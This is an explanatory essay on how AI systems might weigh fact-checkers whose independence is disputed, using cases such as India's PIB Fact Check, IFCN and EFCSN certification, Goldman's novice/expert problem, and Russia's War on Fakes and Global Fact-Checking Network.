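# How AI systems should weight fact-checkers whose independence is contested

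## Why AI systems must choose between fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are organisations that publish judgements on whether specific public claims are true. News companies, charities, universities and governments all run them. AI systems use these judgements mainly to answer questions in chatbots and other assistants, and to label social media posts or show them to fewer people. But fact-checkers sometimes contradict one another, and many are accused of serving a government, a party, a funder or an ideology. A system that meets two opposite judgements on one claim has to choose whether to favour one or give them equal weight.

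In June 2020, two Indian fact-checkers reached opposite conclusions about the same story. After a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops, Indian media reported that the Special Task Force, a police unit in the state of Uttar Pradesh, had told its staff and their families to delete 52 Chinese apps from their phones. On 19 June PIB Fact Check, which the Indian government runs inside its Press Information Bureau (PIB), tweeted that the force had issued no such advisory and stamped "fake news" on a screenshot from Bharat Samachar, a channel that had carried the story. A day later, *PIB Fact Check Blunders Again* (Chaudhuri, 2020) concluded that the order was real. It was published by Alt News, which says it is funded by readers and takes no advertising or corporate money. The task force's inspector general confirmed the order to Alt News, another senior officer spoke about it on video,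 and Bharat Samachar showed the list pinned to a noticeboard at the force's headquarters. The Logical Indian's *PIB Fact Check Erroneously Debunks UP STF Advisory* also concluded that PIB was wrong.

PIB seems to have been right about a different rumour from the same week, that the central government had asked Google and Apple to restrict the apps. India TV rated that rumour false, but relied partly on PIB's own tweet. Alt News was not a detached observer either. Its article calls PIB "the latest tool for bullying journalists and the press". An AI system that rejected every verdict from a party to the dispute would have had very little left to use. Evidence from a named officer and a document posted on a wall settled the matter.

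### Verdicts and source ratings

A fact-check normally has a claim, evidence and a verdict. *Verdicts*, from the Australian fact-checker AAP FactCheck, lists seven: true, mostly true, mixture, mostly false, false, misleading and unproven. The Press Information Bureau uses three: fake, misleading and true. It has no verdict for claims with too little evidence to judge, which is awkward because it must often rule on things its own government has not yet announced. The evidence can also be thin. The bureau defines a fact-check as a social media post that rests on official sources, and its post on the 52 apps denied the claim without providing a document.

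A source rating scores the general reliability of a website or outlet. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, sells these ratings separately from its product for identifying individual false claims. Its *Media Imposter Tracking Center* lists "News Reliability Ratings" beside "False Claim Fingerprints", and includes artificial intelligence and digital platforms among the industries the company serves. An outlet's rating does not show whether a particular claim is true. Bharat Samachar's overall reliability, whatever it may be, was a poor guide to whether the notice on the wall was real. Ratings of fact-checkers have the same limit, since a good fact-checker can get one claim badly wrong.

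### How verdicts reach AI systems

The first way fact-checks reach AI systems is through training text. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and fact-checkers mostly leave theirs open. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is based at the Poynter Institute in the United States and certifies fact-checkers, surveyed its members in February 2026. In its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, 62.8% of respondents said they did not block AI companies' crawlers, 14.6% said they did, and the rest were not sure. Almost all published their fact-checks without a paywall, and only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. A trained model keeps no dependable record of which publisher made which statement, so a developer who distrusts a fact-checker can leave its pages out of the training text but cannot easily discount them afterwards.

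The second route is retrieval, in which the assistant searches for documents and gives them to the model as it answers. The publisher's name usually comes with the text, so the model can take it into account. But the search has already selected which documents the model sees. Somebody who asked about the 52 apps in June 2020 might have got the PIB tweet, the Alt News article or both, depending on how the search engine ranked them.

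The third route uses databases. A platform stores claims with their verdicts and compares new posts with the stored claims, so it decides whom to trust early, when it chooses whose verdicts to admit. India's government tried to make part of that choice itself. Under rules that The Wire describes, an official fact-check unit could have recommended that stories be taken down. The Supreme Court stayed the unit in March 2024, and NDTV's *Government Fact Check* reports that the Bombay High Court struck down the plan that September. PIB Fact Check still operates without that power.

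Readers used to weigh fact-checkers themselves when they chose which fact-check to click on. They do this less now. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that people increasingly ask AI systems to verify things for them.

### The size of the field

The Duke Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which has tracked fact-checking since 2014, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). These projects work in 116 countries and 70 languages, and about two dozen are in India. The number of active projects peaked at 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped.

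Far fewer fact-checkers are certified. The IFCN received 141 replies to its survey, which it says came from 77.5% of its signatories, the organisations certified under its Code of Principles. That implies about 182 signatories in February 2026, or roughly 42% of the Duke count. The share is approximate because the two bodies count somewhat differently. Two other networks compete with the IFCN: the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which certifies European fact-checkers, and the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which the Russian state news agency TASS founded with partners.

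An AI company could have people examine each of the 437 fact-checking projects, if those people knew enough languages. It could not have them examine every verdict the projects publish, so it needs a rule for applying its judgement of an organisation to the individual claims that organisation checks.

### Five kinds of dependence

"Not independent" can mean several different things, and they do different damage.

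State ownership is the most direct form of control over a fact-checker. PIB Fact Check belongs to the Indian government, which can therefore decide which claims the unit checks and what verdicts it gives. This control may affect the choice of claims more than the verdicts. Alt News' *Op Sindoor* (2025) examined 68 fact-checks that PIB posted between 7 and 16 May 2025 about India's strikes on Pakistan and the fighting that followed. Two concerned media outlets, although several Indian channels falsely reported during this period that the navy had destroyed the port of Karachi. The pattern would hold even if all 68 verdicts were correct. Alt News is a long-standing critic of PIB, but the posts are public and anyone can repeat the count.

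State funding is a looser tie, since a government can pay for a fact-checker without choosing its verdicts. Democratic governments provide it too. The IFCN's report lists the end of USAID, the American government's aid agency, among the causes of the field's financial problems, because the agency had supported media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Grants made up 46.2% of the average respondent's revenue in 2025, though the report does not specify how much of that came from governments. None of the respondents described itself as government-affiliated, but an organisation can truthfully say that and still receive government money. A grant from Washington raises the same question about independence as one from Moscow or Delhi.

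A fact-checker can be tied to a party through its owners and staff, or through a ruling party's control of a state body. According to Alt News, by early 2023 PIB had corrected opposition politicians several times but had never corrected a politician from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Part of that imbalance could come from PIB's remit, which covers claims about the central government, since opposition politicians presumably make most of the hostile ones. The remit would be a weaker explanation for the complete absence of corrections to BJP politicians.

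Some fact-checkers also depend on money from platforms. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, supplied 34.3% of the average respondent's revenue in 2025 through its fact-checking programme, and 37.7% of the participants who answered a follow-up question got more than half of their income from it. Stremlau and colleagues point out that Meta's rules forbid participants to check political speech, so the funder influences which claims get checked. This is not evidence that Meta influences the verdicts on other claims, but an organisation that could close without Meta's money has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

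Financial records don't show whether fact-checkers share an ideology. Populist and libertarian critics of Western fact-checkers see them as censors, and part of their charge is that people with a similar outlook choose the claims and judge them by similar standards. This can be true even of a fact-checker that is independent of every owner and funder. The remedy would be a wider range of outlooks among fact-checkers, but the field may be losing some of the variety it has. Ryan reports that The Dispatch, a conservative American site, had published only one piece in its fact-check section since October 2025, though its editor hopes to restart the work.

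### When a verdict counts as evidence

All these worries come down to one test. A verdict is evidence only so far as it would have been different had the facts been different. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a verdict of "false" it is

likelihood ratio = P(verdict "false", if the claim is false) ÷ P(verdict "false", if the claim is true)

If a fact-checker says "false" to 90 of every 100 false claims and, by mistake, to 10 of every 100 true ones, that verdict is nine times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. A reader who began at even odds should now think there is a 90% chance that the claim is false. If a press office denies 90 of every 100 unwelcome reports whether they are true or not, the ratio is 1, and its denial should not change the reader's estimate. The press office would still score 90% on a test made up of false rumours, and the test would reveal the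 problem only if it included true claims that the office had a motive to deny.

The Press Information Bureau's (PIB) fact-checking procedure shows how a likelihood ratio can fall towards 1 without anybody lying. PIB's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe checking claims against government websites, notices and gazettes. An internal order from a state police force would not normally appear in any of these, so the search would find nothing whether or not the order existed.

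A government is the best-placed judge of some facts about itself, such as whether a ministry has launched a scheme. Newslaundry's *The embarrassment that is PIB Fact Check* (2023), though hostile to the Indian government's fact-checking unit, grants that it is useful against dubious WhatsApp forwards. The piece also complains that most of the unit's output on Covid-19 just denied critical reports. The unit's verdicts can be strong evidence about bogus welfare schemes and very weak evidence about a story that embarrasses a minister, so a single trust score for PIB would be wrong about both.

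Inside knowledge does not always prevent mistakes. In December 2020 PIB said that a job notice from the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, was fake. Alt News' *Govt fact-checks its own fact-checking arm PIB on false news* (2020) reports that another arm of the government announced a day later that the notice was genuine, and that PIB deleted its post. Nobody stood to gain from that mistake, so it looks like carelessness. But the tweet about the 52 apps was still up at the time, six months after the police had confirmed the order. Two cases prove little, but they are what one would expect if PIB's verdicts depended more on government statements than on other evidence.

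### Goldman's problem

Philosophers had worked on a more general form of this question well before AI assistants existed. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject for himself. Can he have good reasons to trust one of them over the other? Goldman thought that he sometimes can, and listed five kinds of evidence to look for. Each has a counterpart among fact-checkers:

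- The arguments that the experts give. A fact-check may show its documents and name its witnesses, or it may just deny.
- Agreement from other experts, which here means other fact-checkers' verdicts on the same claim.
- Appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials. For fact-checkers this is mostly certification by the IFCN or the EFCSN.
- Interests and biases, such as who owns the fact-checker, who pays for it, and what they stand to lose from this particular verdict.
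- Track records: how earlier verdicts held up once the facts came out.

Goldman was cautious about arguments because a novice usually cannot assess the "esoteric" statements in them, which only specialists can check. Fact-checks are often easier for a novice to assess. Anyone can inspect a photograph of a noticeboard, and an AI system that reads the two sources on the 52 apps can see which one provided evidence without a theory of institutional independence. Claims about vaccines or inflation are harder for a novice to assess.

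Goldman gave a small proof about how much a second expert's agreement adds. Suppose that experts X and Y both accept a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second fraction, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false. If Y is equally likely to agree in both cases, that fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This holds whether Y follows X 100%, 80% or 40% of the time. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

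In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering rules to make smartphone makers hand over their source code, and PIB called the report fake, according to The Wire. Channeliam's *Government Not Seeking Smartphone Source Code* (2026), presented as a fact-check, then declared the claim debunked on the basis of PIB's denial. NDTV's *Pib Fact Check* notes that Reuters stood by its story. An AI system that simply counted sources would have found two fact-checkers against one news agency, even though both fact-checks rested on the government's word. Official channels repeat that word more widely. News On AIR's *Fact Check Unit in PIB mitigates fake news related to govt* (2026) says that India's state broadcasters pass on verified information in their bulletins and on digital platforms.

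As an example of how interests can matter, Goldman cited a study of research on cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show which studies were wrong, because companies may pick better drugs to test. But it suggests asking how often any fact-checker, state-run or not, rules against the people who run or fund it.

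Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but checking them seems to require the knowledge the novice lacks. His answer was that anyone can later check some statements that only an expert can judge now. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Many disputed political claims become checkable in the same way, when an order leaks or a ministry publishes its figures. The practical difficulty is collecting the cases fairly. The Wire lists five occasions on which PIB got it wrong, three of them about The Wire's own stories. But PIB publishes hundreds of fact-checks a year, and we can't work out an error rate from The Wire's list because it doesn't count the correct verdicts.

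*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that novices should not try to settle the experts' question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified belief either. This objection has force against a person with ten minutes and a search engine. It has less force against an AI system that can read a fact-checker's entire archive, compare its verdicts with evidence that emerged later, and trace a dozen matching verdicts to a single press release. But an assistant that has to reply within seconds cannot contact officials as a reporter can, as Alt News did when it got its answer from the inspector general.

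## How IFCN certification works and what it can show

An AI assistant can at least look up within seconds whether anybody has examined a fact-checker, and in most of the world the examiner is the IFCN. When the IFCN launched its Code of Principles in September 2016, a fact-checker only had to sign it. Orsek and Ozsoy (2020) report in *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* that 35 organisations from 27 countries signed immediately. Facebook announced that December that it would rely on the Code for its fact-checking programme, and the IFCN began vetting signatories a month later. An early list in the IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* had four verified signatories and 40 that had only signed.

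The Code has five principles: non-partisanship and fairness, transparency of sources, transparency of funding and organisation, transparency of methodology, and open and honest corrections. A revision in April 2020 almost tripled the number of detailed criteria, to 31. The most telling ones in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* require a fact-checker to:

- judge equivalent claims by the same standards, whoever made them
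- choose claims mainly for their reach and importance, without concentrating unduly on one side
- identify its significant evidence well enough for readers to repeat the work
- check each key element against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists
- set out the evidence for a claim as well as the evidence against it
- name every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue, and explain who has editorial control
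- correct mistakes openly when somebody provides credible evidence of them.

An AI system can apply several of these criteria to a single fact-check without consulting the IFCN. PIB's undocumented denial about the 52 apps would have failed the criterion on evidence regardless of who owned the bureau.

### From application to badge

An applicant must be a legally registered organisation or a distinct unit of one. It must have published at least one fact-check a week, on average, for six months, or for a year if its country already has five signatories. At least 75% of its fact-checks must cover issues that could affect people's welfare. No state, party or politician may control its editorial output. According to the Nigerian fact-checker Dubawa, in 2024 the IFCN accepted new applications only during fixed windows, and its staff reviewed an eligibility form first.

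An outside assessor then examines the application. Assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the country's politics and press. IFCN staff invite them into a pool, which had 168 members in 2020, 42 of whom carried out assessments that year. The 2020 revision also introduced random sampling of fact-checks, which makes it harder for an applicant to show only its best work. An assessment cost $350 at the time; the applicant paid $200 and the IFCN paid the rest. That pays for someone to read a website and a batch of articles, but hardly for an investigation.

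The assessor makes a recommendation and the IFCN's advisory board votes on it. In 2020 the board had 11 members from certified fact-checkers, and an application needed six of their votes to be approved. The board also had up to four independent members, who could not vote on applications.

Signatories originally had to renew every year through much the same process. Those that have renewed successfully five times now renew every two years, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, the network's June 2025 summary of its own annual report. By then, the average review took about six months, down from as long as ten. The evidence behind a valid certificate can therefore be more than two years old.

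Anyone can complain that a signatory has broken the Code. The IFCN filters the complaints and sends credible ones to assessors. In 2020, the assessors considered them when the signatory came up for renewal. The IFCN can also investigate a signatory or call it in for review before its renewal is due. In 2020 it opened no official investigations and called in one signatory, the Ukrainian fact-checker StopFake. The published commitments don't set out a scale of penalties, so an outsider can't tell which breaches would lead to suspension.

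### How many applicants pass

The IFCN reviewed 226 applications in 2024, 61 from newcomers and 165 from existing signatories, and certified 116. Some of the other 110 may still have been under review at the end of the year, since a review can run into the following year. The IFCN's summary doesn't give the number of rejections or complaints. By June 2025 the network had signatories in 57 countries.

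Orsek and Ozsoy gave more detail for 2020, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They counted 117 applications up to mid-December, 81 successful and 36 pending. Those add up to 117, yet they also reported more than 15 rejections. If the rejections came on top of the 117, about one decision in six was a rejection. They didn't say how many of the rejected applicants were existing signatories, which would have shown whether renewal is a real test.

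Many applicants pass after making changes. The IFCN gives feedback to those that partly meet the criteria, and the most common fixes involve broken links, missing biographies and hard-to-find corrections policies. This probably improves the websites, but it also means that applicants added some of what assessors approve in order to pass.

Between April and December 2020, the IFCN recorded 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged 14 of them legitimate. Many came from one source and concerned one signatory. Many others disputed individual fact-checks made for Facebook, which the IFCN considers outside its responsibility. So the low share of complaints judged legitimate is not evidence that the disputed verdicts were right.

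The IFCN planned a full review of the Code for 2025 and 2026 to address generative AI, collaborative fact-checking and shrinking civic space. The review does not appear to have produced a new Code yet. The published commitments still refer to 31 criteria. In her opening speech at the network's annual conference, published in June 2026, IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan discussed shrinking budgets, accusations of bias and the absence of technology platforms, but not a revised Code (Poynter, 2026).

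### Can an assessor detect state control?

The Code bars organisations whose editorial work is controlled by a state, a party or a politician. It allows funding from these sources for public service journalism if the assessor finds a "clear and unambiguous separation" between the funder and editorial control. So a fact-checker that depends on government grants could qualify, but PIB Fact Check, which is part of the Indian government, could not, even if all its verdicts were correct.

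The assessor judges that separation largely from what the applicant publishes, including a statement on who exercises editorial control, a list of large funders or a statement of ownership, and the biographies of the people in charge. The assessor can also draw on a sample of fact-checks and some knowledge of local politics. This evidence is enough to catch obvious cases, and Orsek and Ozsoy report that assessors found ties to states, parties or politicians and failed applicants over them. It would rarely reveal a phone call from a minister's office, or an editor who drops a story to protect next year's grant. The published commitments don't oblige applicants to hand over internal messages or grant contracts.

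The *Code of Standards* of the EFCSN, the European certifier, requires honest statements about money and conflicts of interest, but concedes that neither the assessors nor the network's Governance Body "have the power needed to verify these statements". The system therefore relies on journalists, rivals or former employees to find false statements. If a statement later turns out to be untrue, the network opens a sanction procedure.

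An applicant's rulings on its funder are probably better evidence of its separation from that funder than any statement of independence. Assessors can look at how often it ruled against the funder and whether it demanded stronger proof before doing so. The Code requires equal standards for equivalent claims, but it does not specifically require assessors to compare how the applicant treats its funder with how it treats others.

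Some applicants fail because of state pressure. Orsek and Ozsoy describe organisations that could not register legally because of restrictions in their countries, and others that hesitated to check domestic claims where the press was not free. The board also excused one applicant from publicly naming its funders because doing so could have endangered people. An AI system therefore cannot tell from a missing certificate whether a fact-checker speaks for a government or is under pressure from one.

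The certifiers also take government money. The IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists the US State Department and the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, among its past and present supporters, along with Google, Meta and several foundations. The European Commission funded the writing of the EFCSN's code, and the network has since received European Union grants, according to the EFCSN. None of this shows that a government has influenced a certification decision. But the IFCN cannot sign its own Code, because it publishes no fact-checks. It publishes a voluntary statement instead, and no assessor has to confirm that it is independent of its funders.

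### The European code

European fact-checkers drew up the EFCSN's code in 2022, and 44 of the 45 voting organisations approved it (EFCSN, 2022). The network now has more than 60 members. Its rules resemble the IFCN's but are stricter in some places.

| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An outside assessor recommends | Two outside assessors, neither of whom knows who the other is |
| Decision | Six votes from board members who work for signatories | Two-thirds of the votes in an 11-person body that members elect |
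| Term | One year, or two after five renewals | Two years |
| Minimum output | One fact-check a week for six or twelve months | Four a month for a year |
| Funders named in public | Those supplying 5% or more of revenue | Those supplying over 5% of income, plus every platform and public funder |

The EFCSN also forbids members to employ anyone who holds a salaried or prominent position in a party, a government, the state, or a public company directly controlled by a party or government. This rule is easier to check than "clear and unambiguous separation" because members must publish the positions and relevant previous roles of their editorial staff, so an outsider can compare the names with lists of officials. But the ban covers only current posts, so a minister's former press officer could edit a member's fact-checks as long as the member disclosed the old job.

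The IFCN's penalties range from a private reprimand to withdrawal of membership, with a ban on reapplying for three to five years. Members must also report significant changes in ownership or governance within a month, and the Governance Body can then demand an early renewal. Otherwise, a buyer could acquire a fact-checker and keep its certification for up to two years.

*Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) gives some evidence of how well members follow this code. It examined how all 62 EFCSN members corrected their own errors between January 2024 and mid-October 2025. It found 490 corrections and coded what each one in a random sample of 299 disclosed.

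Of the 62 members, 61 had a corrections policy and 58 let readers request a correction, but 19 published no corrections in 21 months. Most members published fewer than one correction per hundred fact-checks, and the number of fact-checks an organisation published explained only about 2% of the variation in correction rates. In the sample of corrections, 57% were factual updates that did not change the conclusion, 21% fixed typing or style, and 19% (56 corrections) changed the verdict or the basis for it. If the sample is representative, all the members made a total of about 90 corrections of this last kind in the whole period.

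Those figures don't measure how many errors the members made. A fact-checker with no corrections may be very careful, or it may ignore complaints. FactReview, for example, said in its EFCSN application that it had never needed to correct a published article, so its yearly review considers hypothetical errors. Another applicant's *Annual Review* described real errors, including a fact-check from January 2023 that was correct but poorly sourced. Subtracting points for each admitted error would rank the second organisation lower for being candid.

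The more worrying results concern duties that anyone can check from outside. The EFCSN requires members to tell readers that they can complain to the network, but 18 of the 62 did not. It also requires members to explain how each substantial mistake happened, but 37.5% of all the sampled corrections gave no cause. (Many of those were minor, so this figure overstates the breaches.) Brautović and colleagues used Google Translate for many of the websites and may have missed some notices, but probably not enough to explain 18 failures. These members had passed an audit that covers this rule. If auditors overlook a missing notice, or members remove it later without consequence, a certificate can hardly guarantee compliance with rules that are harder to check.

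### Disputes over certified fact-checkers

In 2018 The Weekly Standard, a conservative American magazine that was a signatory and a Facebook partner, rated an article from the liberal site ThinkProgress false. The headline claimed that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, had said he would kill Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Kavanaugh had not said this; the article inferred it from his testimony, and ThinkProgress defended the headline as a fair reading. An audit of the magazine's funding and methods could not settle a disagreement about what "said" means, and a platform that treats a certified fact-checker's verdict as final has no way to record such a disagreement.

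Facebook's choice of Check Your Fact as a partner in 2019 caused a different dispute, about the parent company. Critics accused The Daily Caller, the conservative site that owns Check Your Fact, of publishing misinformation itself. The IFCN certifies the fact-checking unit, so its audit mostly excludes the rest of the company's journalism. Since 2020 it has also required the parent to have an honest corrections policy and follow it. A system should not treat a unit's certificate as covering its parent's news stories, or give the unit's verdicts less weight merely because of objections to the parent.

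These cases are also evidence against the claim that certification is closed to conservatives, as is the case of The Dispatch, another conservative outlet that became a signatory in 2020. They do not show that the network as a whole is balanced, which would require counting signatories by outlook and comparing their verdicts.

StopFake is the clearest case of the IFCN responding to doubts about a signatory. The IFCN called StopFake in before its certificate expired because of concerns about its non-partisanship, then approved its new application. Orsek and Ozsoy link to the assessment but do not say what the concerns were or what resolved them. StopFake's *Policy for Corrections* (2024) describes the organisation's work in 2023 as refuting disinformation about Russia's war against Ukraine, and says that the appeals it received that year did not typically identify errors. A Ukrainian organisation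 with that focus will inevitably check mostly one side's claims. The Code forbids only undue concentration on one side, and in a war an assessor can reasonably find that one side's claims have greater reach. A reader with different sympathies could object, and the written criteria would not settle the disagreement.

A signatory can also lose its status without being found in breach. In August 2023 Meta suspended RMIT FactLab, a fact-checker at an Australian university, from its fact-checking programme. Critics had accused FactLab of bias in its checks on an upcoming referendum about Indigenous representation, and FactLab's IFCN certificate had expired the previous December. An AI system that recorded only "no longer certified" would have treated an overdue renewal like a finding of misconduct.

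The Albanian fact-checker Faktoje is a member of the EFCSN and first obtained IFCN certification in 2020. In October 2026 several media outlets circulated articles that used its published financial accounts to question its funding and independence. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) calls this a coordinated campaign, and Faktoje links the articles to its work for Meta, including fact-checks about protests in Albania. The EFCSN is defending one of its own members, so it is not a neutral source. But the financial accounts were available because Faktoje had published them voluntarily. An AI system that lowers a fact-checker's weight whenever it finds articles about the fact-checker's funders will punish fact-checkers for disclosing their funding, and will do so several times over if the articles copy one another.

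### Objections to the system

Critics object that fact-checkers certify one another. This is largely true, since only board members from signatory organisations vote on IFCN applications. These members may be lenient towards colleagues, or hard on a newcomer that would compete with them for grants. The IFCN answers that an outside assessor examines each applicant first and that its board represents the field's geographical variety. The EFCSN goes further by excluding its members' staff from the pool of assessors, although its Governance Body also consults members from the applicant's own country, who may be its rivals. Doctors and lawyers often regulate their own professions too, because outsiders know less about the work. Certification by peers is better at catching sloppy methods than at catching assumptions that most of the profession shares, which are what critics of fact-checkers' ideology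 complain about.

The IFCN also helps to finance many of the organisations it judges. In its latest survey, more than half of the organisations that answered a question about IFCN support reported receiving some in 2025, including grants, legal aid and travel. The network therefore has reason to want these organisations to survive, although a bad one could embarrass it.

The Poynter Institute is the parent of both the IFCN and PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers. Poynter's name appears at the top of PolitiFact's website, as on the page carrying Jacobson (2026), *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, and the IFCN describes itself as a business unit of Poynter. Poynter employs all the IFCN's staff, and Poynter's president sits on the advisory board. The president cannot vote on applications, and an external assessor reviews the evidence. These safeguards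 help, but Poynter's employees still run the process and choose who may become an assessor. PolitiFact's certificate is therefore weaker evidence than one held by a fact-checker with no tie to Poynter, though this is no reason to think PolitiFact's verdicts are worse.

The most important objection for AI systems is that a fact-checker can name its funders, link to its sources and still reach the wrong conclusion. The IFCN does consider the quality of sources and evidence, and random sampling gives assessors a chance to notice bad reasoning. However, it does not score verdicts against what later proved to be true, and neither network normally rules on a complaint about a single fact-check. Baybars Orsek, then the IFCN's director, and its adviser Peter Cunliffe-Jones acknowledged in an article for Poynter (2020) that a bad actor could still slip through under the revised Code.

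A reader's comment under that article argued that assessors would probably judge the sampled fact-checks by subjective criteria. A comment under the IFCN's summary from 2025 complained that the network keeps no public record of complaints. The IFCN says its tighter complaints system protects against coordinated harassment, which is believable given the flood of complaints from one source in 2020. It could still publish the number of complaints, the rules cited and the outcomes without exposing anyone to harassment, as it partly did in 2020.

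### What a system can infer

The IFCN says its badge confirms that an organisation "was deemed compliant" when external assessors evaluated it. A system can reasonably conclude that the fact-checker had published regularly, that it had disclosed its main funders unless the IFCN waived the rule, and that an assessor saw no sign of state or party control. This makes crude control less likely. The system still has to estimate a likelihood ratio from the fact-checker's track record, because the badge doesn't provide one.

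An AI system should therefore use a certificate to form its starting estimate of a fact-checker it knows little about, and give the certificate less weight as evidence about the fact-checker's verdicts accumulates. The system should check the IFCN's list of signatories, since the network warns that an organisation that displays the badge but is missing from the list is not a signatory. It should also read the published assessment where there is one, because an assessor's doubts about funding or one-sided selection of claims are more useful than the final approval.

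Certificates from both the IFCN and the EFCSN provide less assurance than two independent audits would, because the codes require similar evidence and some of the same people are involved. The IFCN lists board members from Spain's Maldita and Bosnia's Zašto ne, and both organisations belonged to the group that developed and approved the EFCSN's code. In Goldman's terms, the second certificate helps only to the extent that its assessors would have rejected a fact-checker the first network had wrongly accepted.

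A missing IFCN certificate is weak evidence on its own, because more than half of the world's active fact-checking projects don't have one. Many never apply, so the IFCN has made no decision about them. An AI system should look for the reason a project has no certificate. Proven editorial control by a government is a good reason to discount the project's verdicts about that government, but a short publishing history or the authorities' refusal to register the organisation is not.

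Losing a certificate can be much more informative, depending on how it happened. If a network withdraws it because a fact-checker hid a funder or let a party choose its verdicts, a system should also reconsider older verdicts, since the problem may have started long before anyone discovered it. If the certificate expired, the system should check whether a renewal is pending. Until it knows the reason, it should stop describing the fact-checker as certified and keep weighting its verdicts roughly as the other evidence warrants.

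## State-run and partisan fact-checkers

Whoever has power over a fact-checker can influence which claims it examines, what it concludes and whether it admits mistakes. When the state fully directs a fact-checker, officials can decide all three, though they may rarely need to give orders because the staff know what the organisation is for. A government unit in a country with working courts and rival media controls its own output just as much, but others can show that it was wrong, as happened to PIB over the Intelligence Bureau job notice.

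Party sympathisers can imitate fact-checkers without state help. EU DisinfoLab (2021), a research group in Brussels, described new Spanish sites that copied the names and logos of established fact-checkers, often hid who ran them, and accused the originals of ideological bias. When an ordinary newsroom is accused of leaning left or right, any bias in its fact-checks can arise without instructions. It comes from which claims the staff think are worth checking and how they decide close calls between verdicts such as "half true" and "mostly false".

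### War on Fakes

A Telegram channel called War on Fakes appeared on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had 161 subscribers that evening and more than 625,000 two weeks later, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). DFRLab belongs to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that takes money from Western governments. By May, War on Fakes had at least eight channels, most of them regional, and websites in six languages, according to DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022).

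The War on Fakes channel called itself apolitical and stamped "FAKE" on images in large red letters. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, found that the people behind it described themselves only as administrators of non-political Telegram channels and named none of their writers. Romero (2022) reviewed the channel's articles for PolitiFact in *How 'War on Fakes' uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda* and concluded that many tried to shift blame for atrocities from Russia to Ukraine. Russian ministries and embassies shared the articles.

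Propagandists can also use fact-checks to mislead without publishing anything false. Both sides in a war produce plenty of fakes, and a channel that debunks only the enemy's can be right every time while giving its readers a badly distorted picture. War on Fakes also published false claims, but a more careful successor could rely on selective debunking alone.

In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned Timofey Vasiliev, who ran War on Fakes, and his employer, ANO Dialog, a nonprofit that Moscow's city government created in 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) describes ANO Dialog as closely linked to Russia's presidential administration. It also says that ANO Dialog is "linked to" War on Fakes. A year later, the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* said the EU had named ANO Dialog "the owner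 and operator" of the website. An AI system that repeats the claim should use the EU's narrower wording.

The United States sanctioned ANO Dialog, its subsidiary Dialog Regions and their director, Vladimir Tabak, in September 2024. Tabak had previously worked in the Russian presidential administration. The Treasury alleged that in July 2022 he and ANO Dialog worked on a project to make fake posts, including counterfeit documents, for accounts such as War on Fakes. Britain sanctioned ANO Dialog in October 2024, and Tabak and Vasiliev in May 2026. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) says that the presidential administration gives ANO Dialog its tasks.

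All these governments support Ukraine, and they published their conclusions but not most of the evidence. Britain warns in its paper that some of the analysis uses open sources and that contradictory information may exist. Sanctions are therefore closer to well-informed accusations than to court findings. But an AI system can establish the Russian state's role in Vasiliev's and Tabak's next project without relying on sanctions, because the founders announced that role themselves.

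### The Global Fact-Checking Network

TASS and Dialog Regions agreed to set up the GFCN in November 2024, at a Moscow forum called "Dialog on Fakes 2.0". TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news* names both as co-founders and says Russia's Foreign Ministry supported the forum. The ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, announced on 9 April 2025 that the network's website had opened the day before. The programme of the next forum, Dialog about Fakes (2025), lists Tabak as the GFCN's president. The network nevertheless told the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) that none of its members "represent specific states", according to *The Repost #03* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT, the Australian university that used to run FactLab.

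Tabak described the aim differently in a speech quoted in *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). He proposed to unite fact-checkers "around those who share our views and values" and ruled out working with the existing networks. EDMO adds that the Pravda network, a group of copycat news sites that spread pro-Russian content, promoted the plan.

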